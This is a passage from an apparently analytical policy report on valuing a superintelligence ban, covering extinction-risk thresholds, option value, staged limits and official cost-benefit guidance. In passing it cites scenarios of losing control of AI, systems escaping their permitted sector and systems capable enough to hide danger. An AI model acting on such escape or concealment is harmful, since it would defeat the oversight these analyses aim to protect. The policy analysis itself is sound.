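| AI cuts it to 0.07%, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years | 50% |
| The death rate without AI is 2.5%, for 40 remaining years | 72% |
| No pure time preference | 97.4% |
| No economic growth on either path (Bostrom's case) | 97.1% |

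By the last step, faster growth adds only 0.3 percentage points. Longer life accounts for nearly all the difference, and very long lives count in full because the model doesn't discount future years. Changing only the growth rate confirms this. If superintelligence brought 10% growth but left Bostrom's 40 remaining years unchanged, the acceptable risk at a μ of 2 would be about 5%, almost the same as the table's starting value.

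Counting future people does not explain the gap. Jones counts them, but in his equation births only offset part of the discount rate. His 1% rate can therefore describe either a growing population with a higher rate of time preference or only the people alive today, and the result is 4.9% in both cases.

They make a large difference once the future counts in full. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for some period, and that superintelligence would give people alive today 1,360 extra years each but leave later generations no better off. With no discounting, the acceptable risk depends on how long that period is:

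| Future counted | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Only the 40 years that people alive today have left | 97% |
| 1,000 years | 58% |
| 10,000 years | 12% |
| 100,000 years | 1.3% |

Counting future people can also raise the highest acceptable risk of extinction if AI would lengthen their lives as well. In an example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The population doubles, so someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

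Both calculations compare launching now with never launching. If a safer superintelligence could come later, future generations could have longer lives without anyone taking the full risk today. Concern for those generations is then a reason to delay superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to ban it forever.

### Which premises a government assessor can use

Governments already value policies that prevent deaths, so an official could count longer lives among the forgone gains from a ban. The official would need evidence for the size of the gain and have to discount the gain. A gain of 1,400 years rests on a single, untested assumption about death rates. Even 20 extra years for everyone would be extraordinary by the standards of past medicine.

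British officials have less freedom to choose μ than the academic papers suggest, because they would start from the Treasury's 1 or the review's 1.25. Under Jones's formula, a μ of 1.25 makes an extinction risk of up to 17% acceptable in return for 10% growth alone. An official who chose 2 to make the ban look better, or 1.01 to make it look worse, would depart from British practice.

Officials can count the benefits of a flood wall to people born after it is built, because those people will exist in any case. Official guidance has no comparable rule for a policy that affects whether there are any later generations. An official who multiplies the value of a statistical life by today's population adopts Bostrom's person-affecting premise, perhaps without noticing.

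Growiec and Prettner's formula allows for other answers by multiplying average welfare by the size of the population raised to a power between 0 and 1. At 0, only average welfare matters, and at 1, a population twice as large and equally happy counts as twice as good. Neither government tells its officials which power to use.

Discounting makes the choice less stark than it is for philosophers. Suppose superintelligence would give people alive today 60 more years of life instead of 40, but would leave later generations no better off. In the next table, every year of life has equal value before discounting.

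| Discount rate | Acceptable risk, counting only people alive today | Acceptable risk, counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| None, over the next 1,000 years | 33% | 2% |
| 1.5%, with no time limit | 24% | 12% |
| 3%, with no time limit | 16% | 12% |

The earlier Green Book used the 1.5% rate for health. At 3%, including every future generation lowers the acceptable risk by only about four percentage points, because people born more than a century from now get almost no weight. If a successful launch were only half as likely as not to add the 20 years of life, each figure would fall by roughly half.

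An official could present both columns, much as American agencies report foreign effects separately from domestic ones. Ministers would then see how much of the case for a ban depends on people not yet born.

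## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Under Bostrom's stopping rule, waiting to launch superintelligence is worthwhile because researchers make it safer in the meantime. Waiting can be worthwhile even if the technology does not change, because people may find out whether it is safe before they do something they cannot undo. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

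### Forests and factories

The idea comes from disputes about land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that leaving a wilderness alone has extra value if people may later learn what it is worth. Someone who leaves the land alone this year can still develop it next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it is developed. The extra value exists even for people who don't mind risk, since it comes entirely from being able to act on what they learn. Economists often call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea that depends on disliking risk.

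Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan to run a ring road through public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace every unknown with its expected value will choose the irreversible option too often. Government cost-benefit analysis relies heavily on expected values, so it could have the same bias.

Economists then applied the argument to business. Bernanke (1980) argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the value of the information it would gain. The standard textbook is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, from the CGO, a research centre at Utah State University, quotes the textbook's list of three features most investments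 share: the investor can't recover the full cost, the rewards are uncertain and there is some freedom over timing. Building superintelligence plausibly has the first two, but whether a government has any freedom over timing depends on its rivals.

### Build now or study first

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company build a superintelligent system. The system has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 100, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and doing harm of 400. These are invented welfare figures, measured against a country that uses only permitted AI. Nobody can undo the decision to build. A study would show whether the system is safe, but waiting for the result would reduce any later gain or harm by a tenth.

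Building now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it. But waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 100) = 81, because a government that waits will build only if the system turns out to be safe.

To separate the value of learning from the cost of delay, imagine a government that waited and then built anyway, without a study. It would get 0.9 × 50 = 45. The delay alone therefore costs 5, and the study adds 36, which is the option value. In general, as long as building now would pass the ordinary test:

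$$\text{Option value} = d\,p\,H, \qquad \text{Cost of waiting} = (1-d)\,\bigl[(1-p)\,G - p\,H\bigr]$$

Here *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous, *H* is the harm it would do, *G* is the gain if it is safe and *d* is the share of value left after the delay. Waiting wins when the option value is larger than the cost of waiting, which simplifies to:

$$p\,H > (1-d)\,(1-p)\,G$$

The expected harm has to exceed the part of the expected gain that the delay destroys. In the example, 40 is well above 9.

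With these numbers, building now is better than never building if the chance of danger is below 20%, but it is better than waiting for the study only if that chance is below 2.4%. If the chance is between 2.4% and 20%, a government that considered only "now" and "never" would build too soon.

The next table shows the example with one part changed at a time. If a rival builds first, it does so without waiting for the study. The country then gets only 40 of the gain if the system is safe, but suffers the full harm if the system is dangerous.

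| Case | Option value | Cost of waiting | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 36 | 5 | +31 |
| Delay destroys half the value | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Study misses half of dangerous systems | 18 | 5 | +13 |
| Study misses half, and fails one safe system in five | 1.8 | 5 | −3.2 |
| 50% chance that a rival builds first | 18 | 29.3 | −11.3 |
| Only a 1% chance of danger | 3.6 | 9.5 | −5.9 |

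A small increase in false alarms can make a study worthless. If the weaker study failed one safe system in four instead of one in five, the government would do better to build even after a failed test, so no result could change its decision.

Waiting remains the better choice as long as the chance of a rival building first is below about 37%. That calculation assumes that building first would stop the rival. If the rival would build its own system anyway, the country would be exposed to that system even if it hurried, so hurrying would gain it less.

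### A ban can also be hard to undo

A ban may be hard to lift, whereas the example assumes that a government can stop waiting whenever it likes. The CGO cites a Deloitte estimate that 67.4% of US regulations have never been updated. Many of those rules may have needed no change, so the figure doesn't show that governments tried to change them and failed, but old rules do tend to stay in place.

If there is a 25% chance that a ban stays in force even after the study finds the system safe, waiting is worth 61 instead of 81, still more than the 50 from building now. If instead engineers leave the field during the ban, so that a safe system brings a gain of only 80 when work resumes, waiting is worth 65. If both conditions hold, waiting is worth 49, slightly less than building now.

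*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management literature that making a decision in steps does not automatically create a real option (an option over an actual project rather than a share or bond). The holder also needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses and a real decision to make then. A firm that only waits builds no skills, so the model includes limited pilots as a third choice. The equivalent for a government would be a ban that let some researchers keep studying advanced systems under supervision, which would preserve expertise but leave some of the danger in place.

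Building can be partly reversible too. If people could notice a dangerous system and shut it down before it did any harm, building would be the quickest way to learn. In the example, building now beats waiting if the chance of a timely shutdown is above about 78%. Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion using a model in which society learns about AI's harms by using it. In that model, faster adoption can be right if people can reverse it.

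Climate economists have the same difficulty. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but money spent on replacing power stations can't be recovered either, so they can't tell from uncertainty alone whether to cut emissions sooner or later. Even when only one choice is irreversible, the rule in favour of flexibility is secure mainly for all-or-nothing decisions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that when governments choose how much to do, the rule holds more widely than economists had thought but can fail if people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

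The case for waiting is strongest when a mistaken launch would be harder to reverse than a mistaken ban, and when people can learn something useful without launching. An analyst who claims option value for a ban should say what the government expects to learn, from whom, and what result would lead it to allow the technology.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model gradual learning instead of a single study. The economy in their model has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

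Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever happen. In one numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster, if it happens, takes 20 years on average. The chance falls to 8% after 20 years without one and to 3% after 40. Society should therefore adopt AI first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and add the others as confidence in its safety grows.

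When the two technologies suit a sector equally well, it should switch once:

$$Q_N - Q_O > \pi\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(D-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from the new technology this year. *Q* is the quality of each technology and *g* is its growth rate, with *N* for new and *O* for old. On the right, π is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the total the sector would then lose over all later years, discounted at ρ. *D* is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output.

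Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage, so the damage grows at the same rate as the technology. At a 4% discount rate, a net loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows at 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth also makes a short delay less costly, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

The table applies their formula to their two growth rates, assuming damages of one to five times output and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back.

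| Growth of the new technology | First sectors switch | Sectors using it after 30 years | All sectors have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | 29% | About year 40 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | 14% | Almost year 60 |

With faster growth, the safest sectors should start adoption earlier, but the riskiest should wait much longer. This result depends on damages being large. Where the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

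It also depends on keeping the discount rate at 4% while growth approaches it. Under the Ramsey rule with a μ of 1, the gap between the discount rate and growth would not shrink, and much of the reason for going slower would disappear. The model doesn't work for growth above 4%, which excludes RAND's average simulation with autonomous agents as well as explosive growth.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the risk even while it delays adoption, because the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They defend this assumption by pointing out that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, which is reasonable for chatbots and disinformation. But if a ban stops anyone from building a superintelligence, 20 years without a disaster would provide very little evidence about whether one would be safe.

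In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing risky uses or creating a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. The sandbox resembles a ban on some uses, but it would do little against a system that could escape the sector where it was allowed.

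### Testing before approval

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a regulator should do when a developer is more optimistic than the public and the regulator can't tell how optimistic the developer is. In the first of two periods, the regulator either allows a full release or limits the system to a group of test users. In the second, it uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or withdraw it.

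The right number of test users balances the value of what the regulator might learn against the harm each extra user causes in the meantime. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such testing.

Taxes work less well in their model. A tax on actual damage fails because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay it. A tax on expected damage would have to vary with the developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce their bills. Gans, however, finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that developers ignore any damage beyond what they could be made to pay, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

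If the first release can't be reversed, their policy becomes a single choice between allowing the system and forbidding it. They represent this case by giving the second period no weight, so the model leaves out the possibility of studying a system without releasing it. For superintelligence, the result implies only that testing on the public has no option value if the test itself is the irreversible step. A government would have to learn in some other way, such as from weaker systems or laboratory research.

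### How much safety a pause could buy

The value of a pause depends on how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out what a regulator would need to know before promising to limit both danger and delay. He uses the AI Futures Project's judgements that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that people lose control. The project also judges that a rival could catch up in about a year if the leader stopped, so the regulator in Gan's example can allow 12 months of delay.

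The most advanced system would be about 57 times too dangerous for the monthly limit of close to 1%, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and no policy could both meet the monthly limit and finish on time.

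Under Gan's main policy, the company first uses all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path some months late. Because computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to that path, and can use the rest for safety. If research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value in the first two years.

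In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. An analyst should not cite this as a finding, because the paper sets the productivity of safety research in its model to produce that 40%. The starting risk in both papers is also far above most expert estimates, so a pause could remove many more percentage points of risk than it could from a starting risk of 5%.

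The timing of a pause also matters. Gan accepts that safety research may be more productive later, as Bostrom assumes, but adds that a late pause can't undo risks people have already taken. He also distinguishes the danger of creating a stronger system from the danger of continuing to use existing ones. A pause stops only the first, so an analyst can't assume that waiting is free of risk.

### What official guidance allows

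The UK government describes real options analysis as a way to build flexibility into a proposal that is very uncertain or hard to reverse. It also recommends decision trees for irreversible choices. It warns that the method needs probabilities, which can make the result look more accurate than it is. In the build-or-wait example, reporting the break-even figure, a 2.4% chance of danger, would be more honest than reporting an option value of 36.

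In the United States, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells agencies to consider delaying a decision when they lack data. If waiting would reduce uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, agencies can count the lost chance to wait as a cost of acting immediately, but they must also examine the harm from delay. The draft of the 2023 revision that the CGO quotes suggested this method for cases such as exhaustible resources and endangered species, and the CGO wanted agencies to use it much more widely.

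This guidance doesn't specify which choice counts as waiting. An opponent of a ban could argue that the ban is the irreversible act and that the government should learn more before regulating. A supporter could treat the ban as a way of waiting, since building superintelligence may be irreversible. The CGO takes the first approach to regulation in general, and Acemoglu and Lensman take the second. The draft circular noted that delaying a rule can be especially costly when the rule guards against irreversible harm, which favours the second approach when the harm is extinction. An analyst can avoid this dispute by assigning separate probabilities that the launch and the ban would be irreversible.

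Real cases are less mathematical than the theory. When the US Interior Department planned its offshore oil leases for 2012 to 2017, it discussed the value of waiting but did not calculate it, and opponents sued over the omission. In 2015, a federal appeals court agreed that delay can have real economic value but upheld the plan because it found that methods for measuring that value were not yet established enough to be required. In Britain, the Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan postpones choosing a long-term replacement for London's flood barrier until about 2040 and tracks sea levels in the meantime. Sea levels rise slowly, so planners have decades of warning, which they may not have with AI.

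### Expiry dates, reviews and staged limits

An automatic expiry date may not prevent lock-in, because legislators can renew the ban. An analyst therefore can't count costs only up to that date. Parts of the US Patriot Act of 2001 were due to lapse in 2005, but Congress extended them several times. A five-year ban with an 80% chance of renewal each time will last 25 years on average, the same as a permanent ban with a 20% chance of repeal every five years.

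An expiry date creates option value only if renewal depends on what people have learned. In the build-or-wait example, a ban that lapsed regardless of what the study found would be worth 45, less than the 50 from building at once, because it would delay the benefits and still allow the system to be built even if the study found it dangerous.

The default matters when a legislature may fail to act. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it does nothing after the study. A ban that continued by default would then block a safe system a quarter of the time, and waiting would be worth 61. If the ban expired by default, a dangerous system would go ahead a quarter of the time, and waiting would be worth 72. Expiry is the better default here because building has a positive expected value even without a study. If the chance of danger were above 20%, continuing the ban by default would be better.

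A review date is weaker than either, since a government can publish a review and change nothing. An analyst should credit a review date with option value only in proportion to the chance that the review changes the decision. The Sanders–Casar bill would end its initial pause once the new department was ready to regulate, but that readiness would not by itself show that more advanced systems are safe.

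Raising limits in stages allows some learning along the way. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. They recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far developers can go by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what a company is learning privately or how much it stands to gain. A company that stays below the cap does so because it sees value in caution, and in their model that caution also benefits the public.

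Among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one that a regulator would still want to follow later, whatever has happened by then. That is useful for a government that can't bind its successors. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit and knows the chance that the technology is harmful, given the public evidence.

An assessment treats each stage as a branch of a decision tree with its own costs, risks and possible findings. Suppose the government in the example first allows a smaller system, which brings 40 of the gain immediately. If the design is dangerous, the smaller system causes only 20 of harm and reveals the problem. The two stages together are worth 83, slightly more than the 81 from waiting for the study. But if the smaller system reveals the problem only half the time, they are worth 65. Staged limits work well for dangers that grow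 gradually, but much less well for a danger that appears only once a system is capable enough to hide it.

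## Costs that can be measured and effects that cannot

An analyst who draws a decision tree for a ban needs a number for every branch. Some of those numbers are in company accounts, but nobody can look up how much growth an uninvented technology would have brought. Officials usually put money values on what they can measure and describe the rest in words. For a superintelligence ban, this practice can determine the result before anyone has weighed the growth against the danger.

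### Sorting a ban's effects

| Effect of a ban | Main evidence | How well an analyst can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance (lawyers, audits, reports) | Staff hours and wages under similar rules | Well |
| Stranded investment (data centres and chips that lose value) | Company accounts, resale prices | Well |
| Lost revenue of existing firms | Current sales, estimates of how customers would respond | Fairly |
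| Forgone transformative growth | Economic models, expert forecasts | Poorly |
| Avoided catastrophe | Expert judgement | Poorly |

Analysts can make mistakes even with the effects they measure well. Suppose a company spent $10 billion on a data centre and expected it to earn $12 billion, in present value, from advanced AI. Under the ban, the centre can run only legal AI and earns $7 billion, so the loss is $5 billion. The $10 billion is not part of the loss, because the company has spent it with or without the ban. Adding the centre's fall in value to the lost profits would count the same loss twice, because investors value the centre for those profits.

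Lost revenue also differs from lost welfare. A firm that loses $100 million of sales may save $70 million on electricity and staff, which other firms can then use, so its owners lose $30 million. If its customers would have paid up to $140 million for what they bought, they lose another $40 million. The total loss is $70 million, minus whatever people gain from legal substitutes. The analyst can find the sales figure in the firm's accounts but has to estimate what customers would have paid and how good the substitutes are.

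### Firm costs and vague benefits

A superintelligence ban would impose some firm costs, such as compliance and stranded data centres. But its largest cost is forgone growth, which is as speculative as the catastrophe the ban is meant to avoid. Businesses often complain that regulators impose firm costs in return for vague benefits, and for this ban the complaint is only half right.

The growth rates compared earlier ranged from Acemoglu's 2.07% a year to 30% under explosive growth. After 20 years, the extra income at the top of that range is about 9,000 times the extra income at the bottom. When these gains are converted to welfare at a μ of 1.25, the ratio falls to about 200. The estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI differed by a factor of 66. The benefit of a ban is more uncertain than that because the analyst must also judge how much of the risk the ban would remove.

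An opponent of a ban who dismisses the danger as speculation has to explain why forecasts of economic growth from AI deserve more trust. One fair answer is that growth would arrive gradually. Some of it will appear in productivity figures as companies adopt better AI, so estimates should improve. Extinction would provide no similar data for improving estimates of the risk, and a near miss might not either.

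### Leaving out both, or counting both

Leaving out both speculative effects seems even-handed. The next table shows the results of applying this rule to two bans, using invented present values in billions of dollars. The broad ban covers models that companies already run and has measured costs of $100 billion. The narrow ban covers only future superintelligence and has measured costs of $2 billion.

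| Speculative effects included | Net benefit of broad ban | Net benefit of narrow ban |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −100 | −2 |
| Forgone growth of 1,000 only | −1,100 | −1,002 |
| Avoided catastrophe of 1,000 only | +900 | +998 |
| Growth of 1,000 and catastrophe of 50 | −1,050 | −952 |
| Growth of 50 and catastrophe of 1,000 | +850 | +948 |
| Both at 1,000 | −100 | −2 |

If an analyst leaves out both speculative effects, the growth a ban would give up and the catastrophe it might prevent, every ban fails the cost-benefit test, because everything the analyst can measure well about a ban is a cost. Doing nothing would come out ahead even if catastrophe were nearly certain. Leaving out both effects can also make a ban look too cheap. A legislator might think $2 billion is a small price for caution when the narrow ban would also give up $1,000 billion of growth. Omitting the effects gives the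 right answer only when they roughly cancel out, and the analyst cannot know whether they do without estimating them.

Counting both includes everything that matters, but the result is then mostly the difference between two guesses. The broad ban's net benefit runs from −1,050 to +850, and the carefully measured cost of 100 rarely changes its sign. An analyst can therefore determine the result by choosing the guesses. Using cautious economists' growth forecast and the most worried AI researcher's risk estimate could make a ban look good, and doing the reverse could make it look bad.

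The two guesses are also linked, because both depend on how capable AI becomes. Suppose each effect is equally likely to be 50 or 1,000. If they vary independently, the broad ban has a one-in-four chance of being worth +850 and a one-in-four chance of being worth −1,050. If they always rise and fall together, it is worth −100 every time. The average is −100 in both cases. But a government that learned the true values before deciding would adopt the ban only when it was worth +850, which would gain it 212 on average if the effects are independent and nothing if they are linked. An analyst who simulates the growth and the danger independently will therefore tend to exaggerate the value of waiting for more information.

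A clearer report would put the measured costs in a separate subtotal. Below it, the analyst would give several pairs of values for growth and catastrophe, each pair based on a single view of AI.

### How officials have assessed AI rules

Officials have faced milder versions of this problem when assessing rules that are now law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits a few uses of AI, such as general-purpose social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates the cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

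The full assessment shows how the European Commission calculated that figure. The Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, which it treated as 4–5% of the development cost. It applied this share to an upper forecast of €65 billion of AI investment, then assumed that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk. Checks by outside bodies would add about €100 million. The total leaves out human supervision, which would cost users who needed it €5,000 to €8,000 a year. After two years, that would exceed the €6,000 to €7,000 the Commission counted for each system.

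The benefits have no such figures. A summary table attached to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's (2021) review of the draft lists safer AI and better-protected rights as "not quantifiable". It lists greater trust and faster adoption as "not directly quantifiable", meaning that someone could calculate them with far more data or many assumptions. Forgone growth from a ban would fit that label. An avoided catastrophe would too, at least for an analyst willing to multiply a disputed probability by the value of a statistical life.

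The Commission discussed lost innovation but put no figure on it. It reasoned that compliance would make AI projects more expensive while greater trust would increase demand, and that the net effect would depend on which was larger. It cited a McKinsey forecast that AI could add €2.7 trillion, or 20%, to European output by 2030, but used it as a reason to regulate, because mistrust might slow adoption. If the Act instead reduced that gain by one-thousandth, the loss would be €2.7 billion, more than five times the highest compliance estimate.

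The Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, rejected the first draft. Among other things, it wanted the Commission to consider whether developers would build some high-risk systems outside Europe. The Commission answered in the final version that developers would have no reason to move, since foreign suppliers would face the same requirements when selling in Europe. That argument would not apply to a ban, which would remove the European market. The Board approved the second draft but complained that the Commission had not justified its cost figures or given their sources.

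The Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) drew on the same underlying study but estimated much higher costs, with compliance exceeding €10 billion a year by 2025. It also predicted a 20% fall in European AI investment, as Tech Monitor reported. A Commission official replied that the think tank had applied the requirements to far too many systems. The Commission's and the think tank's estimates differ by a factor of at least 20, even though compliance is supposed to be the easy cost to measure. An analyst of a ban would have the same problem with the definition of superintelligence, because compliance costs can be measured only once it is clear who has to comply.

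Neither side's compliance figure covers the Act's outright prohibitions, the part that most resembles a superintelligence ban. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises studies that count only compliance costs, because they omit the effects of prohibiting systems and any costs that firms pass on to customers.

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027 (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*). The same package also requires cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year, including $835 million for the automated decision-making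 rules.

The only benefit they put a money value on is avoided cybercrime, such as ransomware and identity theft. Those savings come from the audits and risk assessments. They found no data for valuing the benefits of the automated decision-making rules, so only the costs of those rules have a money value.

Behnke and colleagues also estimated effects beyond compliance costs. In their model of the state economy, the $3.5 billion cost reduces investment by $31 billion in the first year and employment by 98,000 jobs, because firms respond to lower profits. Savings from reduced cybercrime later make the effect on growth positive. The lost investment is the closest figure in their summary to an estimate of lost innovation. The California Privacy Protection Agency lists new jobs and innovation among the benefits of its rules. Business groups disagreed, and CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber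 of commerce, argued that the draft rules exceeded the agency's legal powers and would harm consumers.

The EPA's decision to stop pricing some health benefits of cleaner air is a more recent case of one-sided counting, though it doesn't concern AI. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) describes a January 2026 rule on nitrogen oxide from gas turbines, in which the agency reported the costs and savings to businesses in money but the health effects only in words. The agency said it was too uncertain about how pollution spreads, how it affects health and what an early death is worth. Fraas and colleagues object that policymakers will now give health less attention. If officials applied the new standard to a superintelligence ban, they would report the effects on data centres in money but the risk of extinction only in words.

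### What the guidance asks for

Under the current version of Circular A-4, American agencies should express effects in money where they can, in other units where they can't, and in words where they can't quantify them at all. The circular warns that the option with the highest net benefits is not necessarily the best when important effects have no money value. Agencies can use break-even analysis to judge whether an unmeasured effect is likely to be large enough to matter.

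Robinson (2025) reports in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates, and that some don't quantify benefits at all. She doesn't know whether the main cause is missing data, lack of time, or fear of undermining a policy the administration wants.

For rules with an annual economic effect above $1 billion, agencies must formally analyze how likely different costs and benefits are, using simulations or structured surveys of experts if necessary. The department that the Sanders–Casar bill would create would almost certainly write rules above that threshold, so it could not just describe the speculative growth and danger in words. But the circular also allows agencies to present separate scenarios without probabilities when scientific uncertainty is too great. An agency could reasonably use that exception for superintelligence if it applied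 it to both the growth and the danger.

British officials have another technique for effects they cannot price. They compare two options that differ in only one feature, and the difference in cost is what ministers would pay for that feature. For example, officials could compare a licensing scheme with the same scheme plus a ban on self-improving AI. This works well when the costs are measurable, but the extra cost of the ban would be mostly forgone growth, which is unknown. Ministers would therefore have to decide on the ban without knowing its cost or its benefit.

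The usual correction for optimism bias has a similar weakness. The Treasury bases its standard adjustments on the records of past projects. They go up to 24% of the capital cost for an ordinary building and 200% for equipment and development projects. There is no record of past superintelligence bans to base a figure on, and borrowing a figure from other projects could give absurd results. In the earlier starting case, a 40% chance of losing 100 gave an expected loss of 40. Raising this by 200% would give 120, more than the country would lose if transformative AI were certain to arrive. Officials could still apply the correction to the new regulator's budget and computer systems, since governments have plenty of experience with those.

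### A budget for costs alone

Since January 2025, Executive Order 14192 has also required American agencies to keep within a budget for regulatory costs. An agency that issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings must offset the new costs. From the 2026 fiscal year, each agency also has an annual cap on the total cost it can add. Benefits don't count toward this budget, so a $1 billion rule that saves 10,000 lives uses as much of the allowance as a $1 billion rule that saves none.

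In his order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump argues that regulation holds back growth and innovation, and that there are too many rules and guidance documents for people to easily understand their combined burden. A regulatory budget is meant to control that combined burden, which officials can overlook when they judge rules one at a time.

The order leaves cost-benefit analysis in place. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Jeffrey Clark (2025), then the acting head of the White House's regulatory review office, OIRA, wrote that agencies must still weigh benefits under Executive Order 12866 and issue a rule only if the benefits justify its costs. A rule therefore has to pass both this test and the new order's own, but its benefits count only toward the first.

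Whether an effect counts towards the budget depends on whether agencies have traditionally classed it as a cost or a benefit. Clark gives the example of medical savings from safety rules, which agencies treat as benefits and therefore leave out of the budget. By contrast, an agency that lifts a restriction can claim the full value of the activity the restriction had blocked, including gains to consumers and producers. An agency that lifted limits on AI could presumably claim the growth those limits had prevented. It would not have to enter the added risk of catastrophe in the budget, because that risk would be classed as a lost benefit.

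Robinson suggests instead counting the resources needed to carry out a rule as costs and its outcomes as benefits. Forgone growth might then count as a negative benefit and fall outside the budget. This reclassification would leave a ban's net benefit unchanged but could remove most of its budgeted cost.

Agencies also account for the timing of costs in the budget by discounting at 7%, and they assume that rules last forever. In an example from OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, a rule costing $200 million every year has a present value of $2.9 billion, while a one-time saving of $200 million offsets only $14 million a year in costs. OIRA argues that the choice of discount rate matters less here than in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the costs of new rules don't predictably come before or after the savings from repeals.

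That argument doesn't work for a superintelligence ban, whose largest costs would come late. A loss of $100 billion a year starting in 2045 would count in the budget as $24 billion a year at a 7% discount rate, compared with $54 billion at 3%. An agency could offset that loss with much smaller savings from repeals that took effect immediately.

A more basic problem is that the new department would have no old rules to repeal. It could ask the budget office to transfer credit from another agency's repeals. Because Congress had ordered it to write rules, it could meet a deadline first and find the offsets later, but it would still have to find them. Rules for national security are exempt if a benefit-cost analysis shows that security is their main direct benefit and OIRA agrees that further conditions are met. Rules to prevent an AI catastrophe might qualify, so whether the budget applied could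 depend on benefits that are not counted in it.

Clark also narrows the choice of baseline that Circular A-4 leaves open. When agencies write a rule to carry out a new statute, their main analysis must compare the rule with the world before that statute. The department would therefore have to count the growth lost through its rules even where Congress had left it no discretion.

### Benefits of deregulation left in words

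In October 2025, Clark issued a second memo, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, to speed up repeals. It cut the usual time limit for OIRA's review from 90 days to 28, or 14 for rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful. Clark argued that procedural requirements tend to make rulemaking so slow that agencies give up, a problem called "ossification". He also argued that procedures designed to restrain new regulation are less relevant when an agency is removing it.

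The memo lets agencies describe some benefits of deregulation without putting numbers on them. One is personal freedom, which may have value beyond its economic effects. Another is the combined effect of many repeals, which may exceed the sum of their separate effects. Clark's example is cheaper energy, which would help American technology companies and increase AI innovation. An agency repealing limits on AI could make a similar argument. But combined gains can also be smaller than their sum, as in the earlier example of ten government departments.

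Clark tells agencies to quantify whenever they can, partly because courts expect it. For instance, a rule on pesticide disposal needs numbers, but a rule on the use of the American flag on wine labels may not. By that standard, an agency repealing an AI ban should at least try to estimate how much growth and risk the repeal would add.

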